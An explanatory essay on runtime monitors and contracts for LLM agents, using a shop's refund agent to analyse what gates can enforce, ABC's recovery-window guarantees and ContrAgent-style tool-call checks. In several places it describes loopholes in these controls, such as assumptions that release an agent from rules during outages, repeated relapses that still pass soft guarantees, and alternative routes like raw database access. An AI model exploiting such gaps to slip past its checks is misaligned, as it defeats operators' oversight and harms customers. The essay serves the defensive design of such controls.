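Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can respond only by halting the program before its next step. Such a monitor observes a single run, so the rule must be one that a single run can satisfy or violate. Because the monitor can't observe future steps, it must halt the program if the next step would violate the rule. This holds even if a later step might correct the violation, since the program could stop before reaching it. The monitor must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider proved that only safety properties meet these requirements.

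This excludes some rules that a shop might want. One is "the size of a refund must not depend on the customer's nationality". No monitor can judge this from one session, because checking it means comparing what the agent did with what it would have done for another customer. The shop could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as never giving the agent the customer's nationality. A monitor can't enforce the confirmation rule either, but for a different reason. In Schneider's version, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

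Halting never violates a safety property, so a monitor that halted every session before the first step would enforce all of the shop's hard constraints without serving any customers. Schneider makes the same point about policies that are stricter than necessary. A record of zero breaches is therefore worth little without the number of false blocks.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property. "Answer every complaint within five minutes" is a safety property because, once five minutes pass without an answer, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. But halting the agent doesn't prevent the violation, since time keeps passing. Schneider notes that the same rule with a limit in steps is enforceable, because the monitor can prevent further steps.

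*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives a general test for whether a monitor can enforce a rule. It divides events into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. A rule is enforceable only if every violation happens at an event the monitor can prevent. In one of the paper's examples, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can refuse the login, so the rule is enforceable.

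The shop agent's tool calls and messages are preventable, while the customer's messages, the tool results and the clock are only observable. The rule "The agent never writes out a card number" is therefore enforceable, but "No card number ever appears in the chat" isn't, because a customer may type one. If a rule is given as a finite automaton, a program can determine whether it is enforceable, though Basin and colleagues show that this can take a very long time in the worst case.

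### Suppressing and inserting actions

Most gates for agents block a single call and let the agent carry on, rather than halting the session. Ligatti and colleagues analysed monitors that can block actions (suppression), monitors that can add actions (insertion), and monitors that can do both, which they call edit automata. Their analysis requires that the monitor's output always obeys the rule, and that a run which already obeyed the rule keeps its meaning.

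How much the extra powers add depends on how strictly one reads "intact". If the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before it sees the next one, and the program might produce any sequence of actions, then all of these monitors enforce exactly the safety properties. This is because when a trace violates the rule now but could still become compliant, the monitor has to change it in case the program stops there. It can then no longer deliver the compliant trace unaltered.

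If the monitor may delay actions, an edit automaton can enforce any rule on finite runs, provided a program can check whether a run complies. The automaton holds actions back until the sequence so far complies, then releases them all at once. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where customers may take apples and pay for them in either order. The monitor releases the two actions only when both have happened, so no customer can leave with apples they haven't paid for.

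Agents can rarely wait like this. A model that looks up an order can't choose its next action until it has the result, and Ligatti and colleagues say that the strict reading is usually right for such interactive programs. The shop could hold back an outgoing email until the agent has also written the confirmation, since the agent doesn't need anything back from the email. It could also have the monitor insert a standard confirmation after every refund. But the monitor can't insert a supervisor's approval, because only the supervisor can give one. For the shop's three hard constraints, then, the main benefit of suppression is the practical one that a bad call no longer ends the conversation.

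### When the environment is at fault

A session can go wrong even though the agent did what it should. If an assumption about the environment has failed, ContrAgent gives the verdict IDLE instead of FAIL, which is the verdict for an agent that has broken its guarantee. If both have happened, the verdict is still IDLE.

Suppose the shop's contract assumes that the approval service never returns a corrupted record. If the service does return one and the agent pays a refund based on it, the verdict is IDLE, and the shop should repair the service. If the service works but the agent skips it, the verdict is FAIL, and the shop should look at the prompt or the model. A company that counted both cases as agent failures might spend weeks rewriting a sound prompt. The attribution can change during a session because an assumption may fail after the guarantee has failed. Xiao and colleagues therefore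 treat it as provisional until the trace is complete.

An assumption can create a loophole in a hard constraint, because once the assumption has failed, nothing the agent does can turn the verdict to FAIL. If "the approval service is available" were an assumption of the approval rule, an outage would release the agent from the rule just when nobody could approve anything. ContrAgent's gate partly guards against this, because it also reacts to failed assumptions and can withhold the offending tool result from the agent. A simpler precaution is to give hard constraints no assumptions, as Xiao and colleagues do in their refund example. The agent then pays no refunds during an outage.

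### Two meanings of "hard"

So far, "hard" has meant that a monitor makes the forbidden action impossible. In ABC, it is mostly a label for severity, and agents can still violate hard constraints. In Bhardwaj's trial, Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.23 hard-constraint violations per six-turn session while under a contract.

The paper is inconsistent about whether its monitor blocks hard violations or only logs them. One hypothesis for its adversarial test predicts high compliance "because the runtime monitor intercepts and blocks non-compliant actions", but the trial only logged hard violations. After the attacks, the share of hard constraints satisfied was as low as 91.1% for one combination of model and attack. These figures show how the models behaved without blocking, so they don't measure what a gate would have let through.

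A severity label is still useful where prevention is impossible. No monitor can stop a customer from typing a card number into the chat, but the shop may want to treat each case as a serious incident so that staff can delete the number from the records.

### What ABC's hard guarantee promises

ABC attaches a probability to its hard constraints. An agent meets the hard guarantee over a session of T steps if

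Pr[ C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T | all preconditions hold at the start ] ≥ p

C_hard(t) is the share of hard constraints that hold at step t, so the expression in brackets means that the session has no hard violations. Bhardwaj recommends p ≥ 0.99 for safety-critical uses and says p ≥ 0.90 may be enough for agents that only give advice.

With p = 0.99, an agent may breach a hard constraint in one session out of a hundred and still satisfy its contract. If the shop handles 10,000 sessions a month, 100 of them may contain a breach. The guarantee doesn't limit how bad those sessions are. One could contain a single unapproved refund of $20, or fifty of $200 each.

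A monitor also can't enforce p in Schneider's sense. It can check one trace for the safety property "no hard violation in this session", but a requirement that at least 99% of sessions have no hard violation covers many traces. When a breach occurs, the monitor can't tell from that session whether it belongs to the permitted 1%. The company has to estimate p from a fairly large sample. If sessions are independent, it takes 299 in a row without a breach to establish with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. In Bhardwaj's main experiment, GPT-5.2 had no hard violations in its 30 contracted sessions, which by the same calculation establishes only that p is at least about 0.905.

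The averages in the paper measure the share of individual checks that a model passed, which was 88.2% for Mistral Large 3's hard compliance. A session with one failure in 36 checks would score 97% on this measure but count in full against p. The required p also becomes harder to reach as sessions get longer, because every step is another chance to fail.

When a gate enforces the $200 limit, p depends on whether the gate's code is correct and whether the agent can get around it, and no longer on the model's tendency to exceed the limit.

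### Choosing which rules to make hard

The shop should gate a rule only when breaking it does harm that is hard to undo, the monitor can evaluate the condition before the action takes effect, and the check seldom blocks an action the shop would have allowed.

Whether an action can be reversed often depends on the system that receives it. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026), the receiving site declares whether each action is reversible and how risky it is, so the contract's author doesn't have to guess. It is easier to overlook whether the evidence needed to check a rule will exist when the agent acts. "Never refund an item that the customer then fails to return" concerns something severe enough for a hard constraint, but when the agent makes the payment, nobody knows whether the item will come back. The shop would have to replace the rule with one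 about the past, such as "no refund before the warehouse has scanned the parcel".

False blocks can be rare when the tests are exact. Xiao and colleagues replayed their customer-service contracts over recorded sessions from 23 models. For 19 of the models, the contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe sessions, and the worst result was 4.5%, for Llama 3.1 8B. Even 1% would mean up to 100 wrongly refused customers in the shop's 10,000 sessions, so what happens after a false block also matters. Sending the customer to a member of staff takes a few minutes, while ending the conversation may lose the sale.

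Here is how the refund contract's three hard constraints, and two of its soft ones, fare:

| Constraint | Harm hard to undo? | Decidable before the act? | False blocks | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before refund | Yes, the money has left | Yes, from the approval log | Few, except when the log is down | Hard |
| Refund at most $200 | Yes | Yes, the amount is in the call | Almost none | Hard |
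| No card number | Yes, once the message is out | Yes, the text exists before it is sent | Some, from other long numbers | Hard, with a better test |
| At most 120 words | No | Yes | None | Soft |
| Tone at least 0.7 | Rarely | Only by a fallible score | Probably many | Soft |

An exact test isn't a sufficient reason to make a rule a hard constraint. The shop could enforce its word limit without error, but a 130-word message wouldn't harm the customer enough to justify blocking it.

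The card-number rule's pattern also matches many parcel tracking numbers, so the rule can stop the agent from telling customers where their parcels are. Card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and about nine out of ten random numbers fail that calculation. Adding the calculation to the test would remove most of the false blocks and still catch every correctly written card number that the pattern catches.

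### Grave harm and an unreliable detector

The tests conflict when a violation would be serious but the monitor can't recognise it reliably. Suppose the agent can delete customer accounts, and deletion permanently erases warranties and store credit. The shop allows this only if the account holder really wants it. A language-model judge would have to decide whether a customer who writes "I'm finished with you people, delete everything" means it or is angry about a late parcel.

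Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 account deletions a month, ten of them unwanted, and the judge misclassifies one in ten of both the wanted and the unwanted deletions. Used as a gate, the judge would stop nine unwanted deletions, let one through, and refuse 99 genuine customer requests. A stricter threshold might stop the tenth unwanted deletion, but it would refuse more genuine requests. Calling the rule hard doesn't help with the deletion that gets through, because the monitor records it as compliant.

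The shop could have a person decide. AgentBound, a design by Kaul and colleagues, allows for this by giving each proposed action one of three verdicts: permit, review or deny. The action is checked separately against the agent's access rights, its owner's rules, and the receiving site's description of what the action does. Each check produces a verdict, and the strictest one applies. An action under review can't run until a human approves it, and approval can't override a denial. Kaul and colleagues have not yet reported any test results.

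If staff review only the 108 deletions that the judge flagged, the one it missed still goes through. If they review all 1,000, the rule becomes "no deletion before approval", which the monitor can check exactly with the same three-state table as for refunds. A staff member then makes the difficult judgement. They can telephone the customer, but they can also be wrong, particularly after approving several hundred genuine requests in a row.

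The other option is to remove the tool. The shop could give the agent a function that only deactivates an account, and have staff erase the account after 30 days unless the customer objects. The agent then cannot delete anything, so no detector is needed, provided there is no other route to the same result. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending them that its author has identified, and some ways may be buried deep in the system. An agent that also had general write access to the customer database could erase an account with one command.

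Removing a capability is less useful when the harm lies in what the agent writes. The shop's agent might tell a customer to open a coffee machine that is still plugged in, but the shop can't take away its ability to write replies. The shop could instead send every reply about electrical faults to a technician, or restrict the agent to repair instructions that a technician has written in advance. Either rule will delay or block some harmless answers. If the shop identifies these cases by the fault code on the customer's form, the monitor can apply the rule without determining whether the advice is dangerous.

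## Soft constraints and the recovery window

The other five constraints in the refund contract are soft: tone, citing the policy, length, stating the next step, and the customer's language. If the agent breaks one, it can usually correct the problem in its next reply. The shop still has to decide how many may fail at once, and for how long. ABC uses two numbers for this, the tolerance δ and the recovery window k.

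### The soft guarantee

ABC first reduces the soft constraints to one number per step, the soft compliance score:

C_soft(t) = (number of soft constraints that hold at step t) / (number of soft constraints)

All constraints count equally, so the refund contract's score is always 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Bhardwaj then requires that

Pr[ for every t from 0 to T: if C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, then C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ for some t′ from t to min(t + k, T) | all preconditions hold at the start ] ≥ p

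Whenever the score drops below 1 − δ, it must return to that level within k steps and before the session ends. At least a share p of sessions must meet this condition. An agent that meets both this guarantee and the hard one "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" its contract.

The definition applies p to the two guarantees separately. With p = 0.95, 5% of sessions may breach a hard constraint and a different 5% may break the soft guarantee, so up to 10% of sessions can fail one of them while the agent still satisfies its contract.

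Bhardwaj explains δ = 0.1 as allowing up to 10% of the soft constraints to fail at any step, but a contract with fewer than ten soft constraints then allows no failures, because a single failure already exceeds 10%. In the refund contract, one failure lowers the score to 0.8, so δ = 0.1 has the same effect as δ = 0.

### Ten turns of a conversation

Here is a longer conversation under the refund contract, with δ = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. The last column counts how many turns in a row the score has been below the threshold.

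| Turn | Soft constraints that fail | Score | Turns in a row below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | tone | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | tone, policy | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | tone, policy | 0.6 | 2 |
| 5 | tone | 0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | none | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7 | policy, length, next step | 0.4 | 1 |
| 8 | policy, next step | 0.6 | 2 |
| 9 | policy, next step | 0.6 | 3 |
| 10 | next step | 0.8 | 0 |

The first drop begins at turn 3 and ends two steps later, at turn 5, so it is acceptable with k = 2. The second drop begins at turn 7, so with k = 2 the score has to reach 0.8 by turn 9. It doesn't, so the session fails, and the monitor can report the failure at that turn. With k = 3 the deadline moves to turn 10, when the score is back at 0.8, and the session passes.

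The size of a drop does not affect the verdicts. They would have been the same if the agent had broken all five constraints at turns 7, 8 and 9.

### What the guarantee lets through

An agent can drop below the threshold again as soon as it has recovered. With k = 2, it may repeatedly write two bad replies followed by one acceptable reply. Each drop ends within two steps, so a 30-turn session can pass with 20 turns below the threshold. In general, the agent may spend k of every k + 1 steps below the threshold. Raising k to 3, which let the ten-turn conversation pass, also raises this share from two thirds to three quarters.

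A soft constraint can also stay broken indefinitely. With five soft constraints and δ = 0.2, one failure leaves the score at 0.8, which is not low enough to start the recovery window. The shop's agent could answer every Spanish-speaking customer in English for the whole session and still satisfy the soft guarantee.

This may have happened in practice. In the trial of ABC on live models, GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 soft violations per six-turn session, almost exactly one per turn, and its average soft score was 0.831. Those figures fit a contract with six soft constraints, one of which failed on nearly every turn. Bhardwaj's published averages don't show whether the same constraint failed each time. If it did, a tolerance of 0.2 would have hidden the failure, because five out of six is 0.833, which is within 0.2 of a perfect score.

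Pooling the constraints into one score makes both problems worse. In the ten-turn conversation, the tone was wrong for four turns (2 to 5), and the next step was missing for another four (7 to 10). If each constraint had its own window of k = 3, the session would fail at turn 5, but with the pooled score it passes. ABC's soft guarantee uses the pooled score, but an earlier definition in the same paper requires each soft constraint to recover separately. AgentAssert, the monitor, also tracks each constraint separately, but it counts recovery attempts rather than steps. A company that sets k = 3 should check which of these rules applies.

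The end of a session causes the opposite problem, a verdict that is too strict. The formula cuts the window off at step T, so if the score drops at the very last step, there is no later step at which it could recover. Nine perfect turns followed by one with a score of 0.6 make a failed session, however large k is. This limits the p that an agent can reach. If the final reply is below the threshold in 6% of sessions, no recovery window will get the shop to p = 0.95. (ABC's traces also end in a state with no action after it, so the score at step T isn't properly defined for constraints on actions.)

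One could defend the strict verdict because a customer who leaves after a bad reply never gets a better one, but it makes the same reply pass or fail depending on whether the customer writes again, which the agent doesn't control. Bhardwaj also states the guarantee in temporal logic without a cut-off, so the two versions give different verdicts on exactly these sessions.

ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, also counts any obligation still open at the end of a session as a failure, but its monitor first sends the agent a message listing what is still open. This is more useful because the shop's agent could then send one more message with the missing next step.

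The remaining flaw is in the earlier definition, which describes contract satisfaction without probabilities. Of its four conditions, the second requires every invariant, hard or soft, to hold at every state, and the third requires every governance constraint, hard or soft, to hold for every action. The fourth requires a violated soft constraint to recover within k steps, but it never applies, because an agent that meets the second and third conditions never violates a soft constraint. Bhardwaj calls this definition too stringent for language models and then gives a probabilistic one, which doesn't have the problem. Restricting the second and third conditions to hard constraints would fix the flaw. It matters because ABC's first theorem about joining agents into chains relies on the strict definition, and so covers only agents that never break a soft constraint.

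### A deadline makes recovery a safety property

Bhardwaj classifies hard constraints as safety properties and soft constraints as "bounded liveness", meaning that something good happens within k steps. But under Alpern and Schneider's classification, which the paper cites, a recovery rule with a deadline is also a safety property.

In that classification, as restated in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), any finite beginning of a trace can be continued so that it satisfies a liveness property. Suppose k = 2 and the score has been below the threshold for three turns in a row. The agent has missed the deadline, and no later reply can change that. Every violation is settled at a definite turn in this way, so the rule is a safety property, not a liveness property.

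The result is well known for rules with deadlines in general. The slides for *On Synthesizing Controllers from Bounded-Response Properties* state that such rules correspond to safety properties and that liveness properties leave out the deadline. Nickovic's thesis applies this by translating rules with deadlines into automata and then using a method for safety properties to build a controller that obeys them.

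Without the deadline, the rule would be "after every drop, the score eventually recovers". As with the rule that a confirmation must follow every refund, we couldn't tell whether the agent had met it or broken it until the session ended. Bhardwaj is therefore right to insist on a deadline, and says that in operation a promise to recover at some point is indistinguishable from no promise.

The classification matters in practice because a gate can enforce many safety properties. The monitor needs only the counter in the last column of the ten-turn table. If k = 2 and the counter stands at 2, one more bad reply would break the rule, so the gate holds back the next reply unless it reaches the threshold. The soft constraint thus becomes a hard one on the last step of its window. The shop would need to run its tone classifier before sending the reply and have an approved standard reply ready in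 case the agent can't produce a good one. ABC's monitor instead attempts corrections during the window and escalates when they run out.

This no longer works if customers can leave whenever they like, because of the cut-off at the end of the session. A session that stops one turn after a drop fails, although it would have passed if it had continued. The gate can't keep the customer in the chat, so it could guarantee a pass only by never letting a reply fall below the threshold. The soft constraints would then be hard from the first step, and the recovery window would have no use.

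### Older limits on temporary failure

Bhardwaj claims to be the first to introduce a bounded recovery period, based on a comparison with Design by Contract and runtime verification. According to the paper, both treat compliance as pass or fail and make no allowance for recovery within a limited time.

That comparison omits real-time scheduling, which had the same rule decades ago. "Recover within k steps" means that at least one of any k + 1 consecutive steps must score at or above the threshold. In 1995, Hamdaoui and Ramanathan introduced (m, k)-firm deadlines, which require at least m of any k consecutive requests to meet their deadlines. Goossens (2008), in *(m,k)-firm constraints and DBP scheduling*, places these between hard and soft deadlines. With m = 1 and a window one step longer than ABC's k, the (m, k)-firm rule is the same as ABC's soft rule, apart from the cut-off.

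Bernat, Burns and Llamosí (2001), in *Weakly hard real-time systems*, extended the idea to four kinds of limit and worked out when one is harder to satisfy than another. Their argument was that even most hard real-time systems can miss some deadlines if this happens in a known and predictable way. Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, list the four limits, each of which applies to any window of a given length:

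- at most a certain number of missed deadlines
- at least a certain number of met deadlines
- at most a certain number of misses in a row
- at least a certain number of met deadlines in a row

The limit on misses in a row is ABC's k. Attaching a probability to such a limit also has a precedent in Hamdaoui and Ramanathan's 1997 paper on how likely a stream of requests is to violate its (m, k) limit.

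The novelty claim may hold in its narrow form, since none of these papers is about contracts for software agents and the combination of p, δ and k does seem to be new. The remark about runtime verification is harder to defend, because a specification language with an explicit recovery deadline, described below, existed by 2022. The older work also contains fixes for most of the flaws above.

**Counting over a longer window.** ABC's rule permits k bad steps in any k + 1, which is the most lenient limit of its kind for a given k. The shop could instead allow at most two bad turns in any ten. The ten-turn conversation then fails at turn 7, its third bad turn. A 30-turn session can contain at most six bad turns, whereas ABC's rule with k = 2 would accept up to 20. The longer window still limits consecutive failures, because three bad turns in a row also exceed the limit of two in ten.

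A counting rule also depends only on the current and earlier turns, so a bad last turn adds one to the count and needs no special treatment. But the first turns of a session have fewer than nine turns before them, so the monitor needs an assumed history to fill the gap. Goossens studied this problem for a scheduler that gives priority to the task closest to violating its limit. Researchers usually assumed that all earlier deadlines had been met. In one example with two tasks, that assumption led to a violation at time 16, but the same tasks stayed within their limits when the assumed history included some missed deadlines. Even a history that already violated the limit worked.

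The shop's monitor only counts bad replies, so a clean history can't cause violations in this way. But if a customer returns three times in an afternoon, the agent is allowed another two bad replies each time. To prevent that, the shop should store the count with the customer's case.

**Requiring the recovery to last.** Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, were concerned with machines under software control, such as self-driving cars. A car should stay in its lane, but a crowding neighbour may force it out for a moment. A rule that it must always stay in lane is too strict. A rule that it must always return is too weak, because the car could return and leave again at once. They therefore ask for two things, recoverability and durability:

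R(α, β) = ¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ

Here φ is the condition (the car is in its lane), U means "until", G means "always", and the brackets give time limits. After a violation, φ must become true within α steps and then stay true for β steps.

ABC's rule is nearly the same as a pattern that Chen and colleagues consider, "whenever φ is false, it becomes true within a certain time". They reject it because it doesn't require φ to stay true for any length of time afterwards. For the shop, φ would be "the score is at least 0.8", and α would be k. With α = 3 and β = 3, the ten-turn conversation fails. The agent recovers at turn 5, within the time limit, but the score stays up for only two turns, not the required three, before it drops again at turn 7. Adding the durability requirement lowers the largest possible share of bad steps from k/(k + 1) to k/(k + β), which is 20% for k = 2 and β = 8.

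Anyone who adapts the formula should apply it only at steps where φ is false. If it is applied at every step, it also fails at the last step before a new lapse, where φ is true but doesn't last, so the agent is not allowed to relapse at all.

Besides judging whether a recovery passes or fails, Chen and colleagues measure how far ahead of the deadline it came and how much longer than required it lasted. A recovery scored (3, 3) was quicker but less durable than one scored (2, 5), and they keep both without ranking one above the other. In *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Paoletti (2022) built a controller that treats speed and durability as separate goals and returns the whole set of best compromises. An agent may face a similar choice between quickly patching one bad reply and taking longer to correct whatever in the conversation keeps producing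 bad replies.

Durability does not determine how to score a drop near the end of a session. The method applies only to traces long enough to decide the formula, so such a drop is left undecided. This is at least more honest than counting it as a failure, provided the shop reports how many sessions ended undecided.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) also uses a number k for recovery, but k limits something else. The shield is a small circuit between a complex piece of hardware and the outside world. One example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. When the controller is about to break one of these rules, the shield changes the signal in the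 same time step, so the outside world never gets a forbidden output.

After the controller violates a rule, the shield's output may differ from the controller's for at most k steps in a row, including the first. If the controller commits a second violation during those k steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer aims to keep its output close to the controller's. Recovery therefore means the return to normal operation, and the rules hold throughout. This design assumes that violations are rare. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant without this assumption, in which a second violation restarts the count.

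A program can construct such a shield automatically because traffic lights have only a few possible outputs and the rules are small automata. No comparable method can compute the nearest polite version of a rude email. The shop could still borrow the fail-safe mode by having the monitor switch the rest of the conversation to replies written in advance by staff if the agent relapses shortly after a recovery.

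Here is how the rules deal with the flaws of ABC's window:

| Rule | Relapse right after recovery | One constraint broken for ever | Drop on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC's window | Allowed | Allowed, if δ covers it | Always fails |
| At most m bad steps in any K | Limited | Caught only if each constraint has its own count | Counts as one bad step |
| Recovery that must last β steps | Not allowed for β steps | Caught only if each constraint has its own rule | Left undecided |
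| Stabilizing shield | Corrected at once; triggers the fail-safe mode only if it falls within the k-step recovery period | Can't occur in the output | Corrected at once |

For the shop, the best replacement is probably a count for each constraint. It needs very little memory, staff can understand it without temporal logic, and it deals with all three flaws. Durability is better when relapses are the main problem, as when the agent keeps returning to English after each correction.

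### Choosing the window from the harm

A recovery window makes sense only for a condition that the agent can make true again. Bhardwaj lists token-budget warnings among the soft constraints. If the budget applies to each reply, the agent can recover by writing a shorter one, but if it applies to the whole session, the agent can't recover because the total never goes down. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets cumulative budgets for such quantities and ends the contract when one runs out. The paper mentions a system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. A rule about single steps could easily have missed this, since each request may have looked reasonable.

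For conditions that can recover, ABC gives no method for setting k. Control engineers choose such limits by their consequences. *SAW* examines whether a machine stays safe under every pattern of missed deadlines that a given limit allows. Vreman and colleagues examine whether it stays stable, and show that this depends on what happens after a miss, such as whether the motor keeps its previous command or gets a command of zero. Likewise, to set k, the shop has to know whether a bad reply reaches the customer or the monitor holds it back.

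The shop can estimate what a bad reply costs, even though it has no equations for a customer's patience. Suppose that each reply in the wrong tone costs an average of $1 in lost goodwill, and that handing the conversation to a member of staff costs $5. In the shop's recorded sessions, the agent gets the next reply right 70% of the time after a first bad one. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 40% on the following turn and 10% on each turn after that. When the window runs out, the monitor hands the conversation to staff.

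The expected cost of one lapse is then:

| Window | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 1 + 5 | $6.00 |
| k = 1 | 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 5) | $2.80 |
| k = 2 | 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.6 × (1 + 5)) | $2.38 |
| k = 3 | 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 × (1 + 5))) | $2.45 |

The best window is k = 2. There is a shortcut that avoids the table. If a bad reply costs h, a handover costs E, and the agent's chance of recovering at the next turn is r, then waiting one more turn is worthwhile as long as

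r > h / (h + E)

For tone, this threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The 70% and 40% chances are above it and the 10% chance is below it, so the shop should wait two turns and no longer.

If a reply in the wrong language instead costs $10, because the customer can't use it at all, the limit is 10/15, or 67%. With the same recovery chances, the best window is then k = 1. At $20 per bad reply, the limit is 80%, which the agent's recovery chances never reach, so k should be 0 and every lapse counts as a breach. In that case, the shop should consider making the rule hard and enforcing it with a gate.

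A limited window makes sense because a lapse that has persisted after two corrections is usually harder to fix than a new one. If the agent's chance of recovering stayed at 40% however long the lapse had lasted, the shortcut's comparison would come out the same at every turn, and the shop should hand over either at once or never. Recovery rates in the ABC trial differed widely between models, so the shop should measure them again whenever it changes models.

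The calculation covers one lapse, but the agent may have several. Under ABC's rule with k = 2, the worst 30-turn session that still passes has 20 replies in the wrong tone, which cost $20. If the shop wants to keep this below $10, it can allow at most two bad replies in any ten, which limits the session to six bad replies costing $6.

The tolerance δ is harder to choose well because it weights all constraints equally. Suppose the harm per failed reply is $10 for language, $2 for a missing next step, $1 for tone, $0.50 for a missing policy number and $0.10 for length. With δ = 0.2, the agent may break any one of these constraints indefinitely, so the shop accepts up to $10 of harm per turn. With δ = 0, a 125-word reply starts the recovery clock, though it does only $0.10 of harm. Values between 0 and 0.2 have the same effect as 0, because breaking one of five constraints is already a shortfall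 of 0.2. The shop would do better to give each constraint its own window and use a tolerance only within a group of constraints whose violations do similar, minor harm.

One advantage of a tolerance is that it absorbs mistakes by the judge. With three model-judged constraints and the 2.5% rate of independent false alarms used earlier, about 7.3% of flawless replies would have at least one false failure, but only 0.18% would have the two or more needed to start the recovery window at δ = 0.2. If the shop sets δ to 0, the window can absorb most false alarms instead, because the next reply will usually pass. The last turn has no next reply, so with ABC's cut-off, false alarms on that turn alone would fail 7.3% of flawless sessions, and the contract could not meet its p of 0.95. The shop should therefore change how it judges the end of a session before it lowers the tolerance.

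## Checking an action before it takes effect

A recovery window doesn't help with a refund that the shop should never have paid, so the hard constraints need a gate.

### One refund at the gate

Suppose a customer reports that a $150 kettle arrived broken, and the shop has added a fourth hard rule to the refund contract: at most one refund per session. The agent calls the refund tool immediately, without asking a supervisor. Under the procedure that Xiao and colleagues describe for ContrAgent, the gate would deal with this call as follows:

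1. A hook in the software that runs the agent intercepts the call before the payment system receives it.
2. The monitor evaluates its tests on the proposed call. The tool is "refund", the amount is $150, and no approval is on record. It also updates its counters provisionally, so the number of refunds goes from 0 to 1.
3. The monitor moves each rule forward by one action using these values. The amount and the count are within their limits, but the approval rule fails for good, so the gate refuses the call.
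4. The monitor rolls the refused call back. It removes the call from the trace and resets the refund count to 0.
5. The agent receives a structured message as the result of its call. This contains the identifier of the contract, a short explanation and, where there is one, the required next action, which here is to ask for approval.

Without the rollback, the count would stay at 1, and the gate would later refuse the properly approved refund because it would be the second. The rest of the session might go like this:

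| Agent's action | Approval on record | Refund count during the check | Verdict | Count afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $150 | No | 1 | Refused | 0 |
| Ask for approval | No | 0 | Allowed; the tool returns "approved" | 0 |
| Refund $150 | Yes | 1 | Allowed | 1 |
| Refund $150 again | Yes | 2 | Refused | 1 |

Whether the gate was right to block the call in the last row depends on why the agent tried again. ContrAgent's counter counts calls, not payments. If the payment system timed out on the third action without paying the customer, the gate is now blocking a legitimate refund. The shop could count only refunds that the payment system has confirmed, but then a payment that went through just before the time-out might be sent twice. The agent should check the status of the first payment before it retries, and the shop can make that check a rule too.

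By default, ContrAgent blocks a call that violates a contract, but the contract can instead redirect the call to a safe alternative or escalate it to a human. Escalation would suit the $200 limit, because a supervisor may be allowed to pay more. If the shop has a tool that only deactivates customer accounts, the contract could redirect attempts to delete them to that tool.

The gate can also require an action. If a rule requires a confirmation as the agent's next action after a refund, ContrAgent notifies the agent as soon as it accepts the refund, and then refuses any other action. If two departments' rules require different next actions after a refund, they have a trigger-dependent conflict, which ContrAgent's test for contradictions can miss. Because the gate checks each contract separately, it accepts the refund and then refuses every possible next action, so the agent is stuck after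 the money has been sent.

### Where to put the check

A monitor can intervene at several points in the agent's loop, and the later it does so, the less it can prevent.

| Where the check sits | What it can still prevent | What it is too late for |
|---|---|---|
| While the model writes the tool call | The call and all its effects | Nothing outside the model |
| On the finished tool call | The call and all its effects | Nothing outside the model |
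| On the tool's result | The agent reading or passing on the data | Whatever the tool did |
| On the message before delivery | The customer reading it | Every earlier tool call |
| After the session | The same mistake in later sessions | Everything in this session |

**On the finished tool call.** AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), is an early and fairly simple design for checking an action at this point. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. For the shop, a call to the refund tool could trigger a rule that checks whether the amount is above $200 and, if it is, asks the user to confirm. Asking the user works when the user bears the risk, as with a personal assistant that spends its owner's money. It doesn't protect the shop, because the user is the customer, who would confirm a refund of any size. AgentSpec can also make the agent examine its own behaviour,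 but this leaves the decision with the model.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a tool call as the model generates it. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs, Agent-C makes the model rewrite it. Once the call is complete, a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, tests whether the session including this call could still satisfy every rule. If it couldn't, Agent-C rewinds the model to the point before the tool's name and has it write a different call. After a fixed number of failures, the agent gets an error message.

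The solver examines only finished calls, so Agent-C can prevent the same things as a check at the tool call. Its advantage is that rewinding wastes less text than starting again. Agent-C can't rewind models that are available only through a web service, so it discards the whole answer and prompts the model again, which makes it an ordinary tool-call check with automatic retries.

Agent-C's rule language is more interesting than its position. It can compare the arguments of two calls, so the shop could tie each approval to an order:

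```text
before(refund(order=o1), True,
       f:request_approval(order=o2),
       o1 == o2 && output(f) == "approved")
```

The agent may now refund an order only if it has already requested and received approval for that order. This partly fixes the refund contract, where one approval covered refunds to anybody, but it still doesn't limit how many refunds the agent makes on that order. A rule can also use the tools' own data, for instance to check whether a refund is going to the card that paid for the order, even if nobody mentioned the card during the session.

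ContrAgent checks a tool's result before the agent receives it and can withhold it. This is useful when the tool only reads data. For example, if the order system returns a full card number, ContrAgent can keep the number from the model so that the model can't leak it. But withholding the result of a refund doesn't undo the refund, as Xiao and colleagues point out for tool effects in general.

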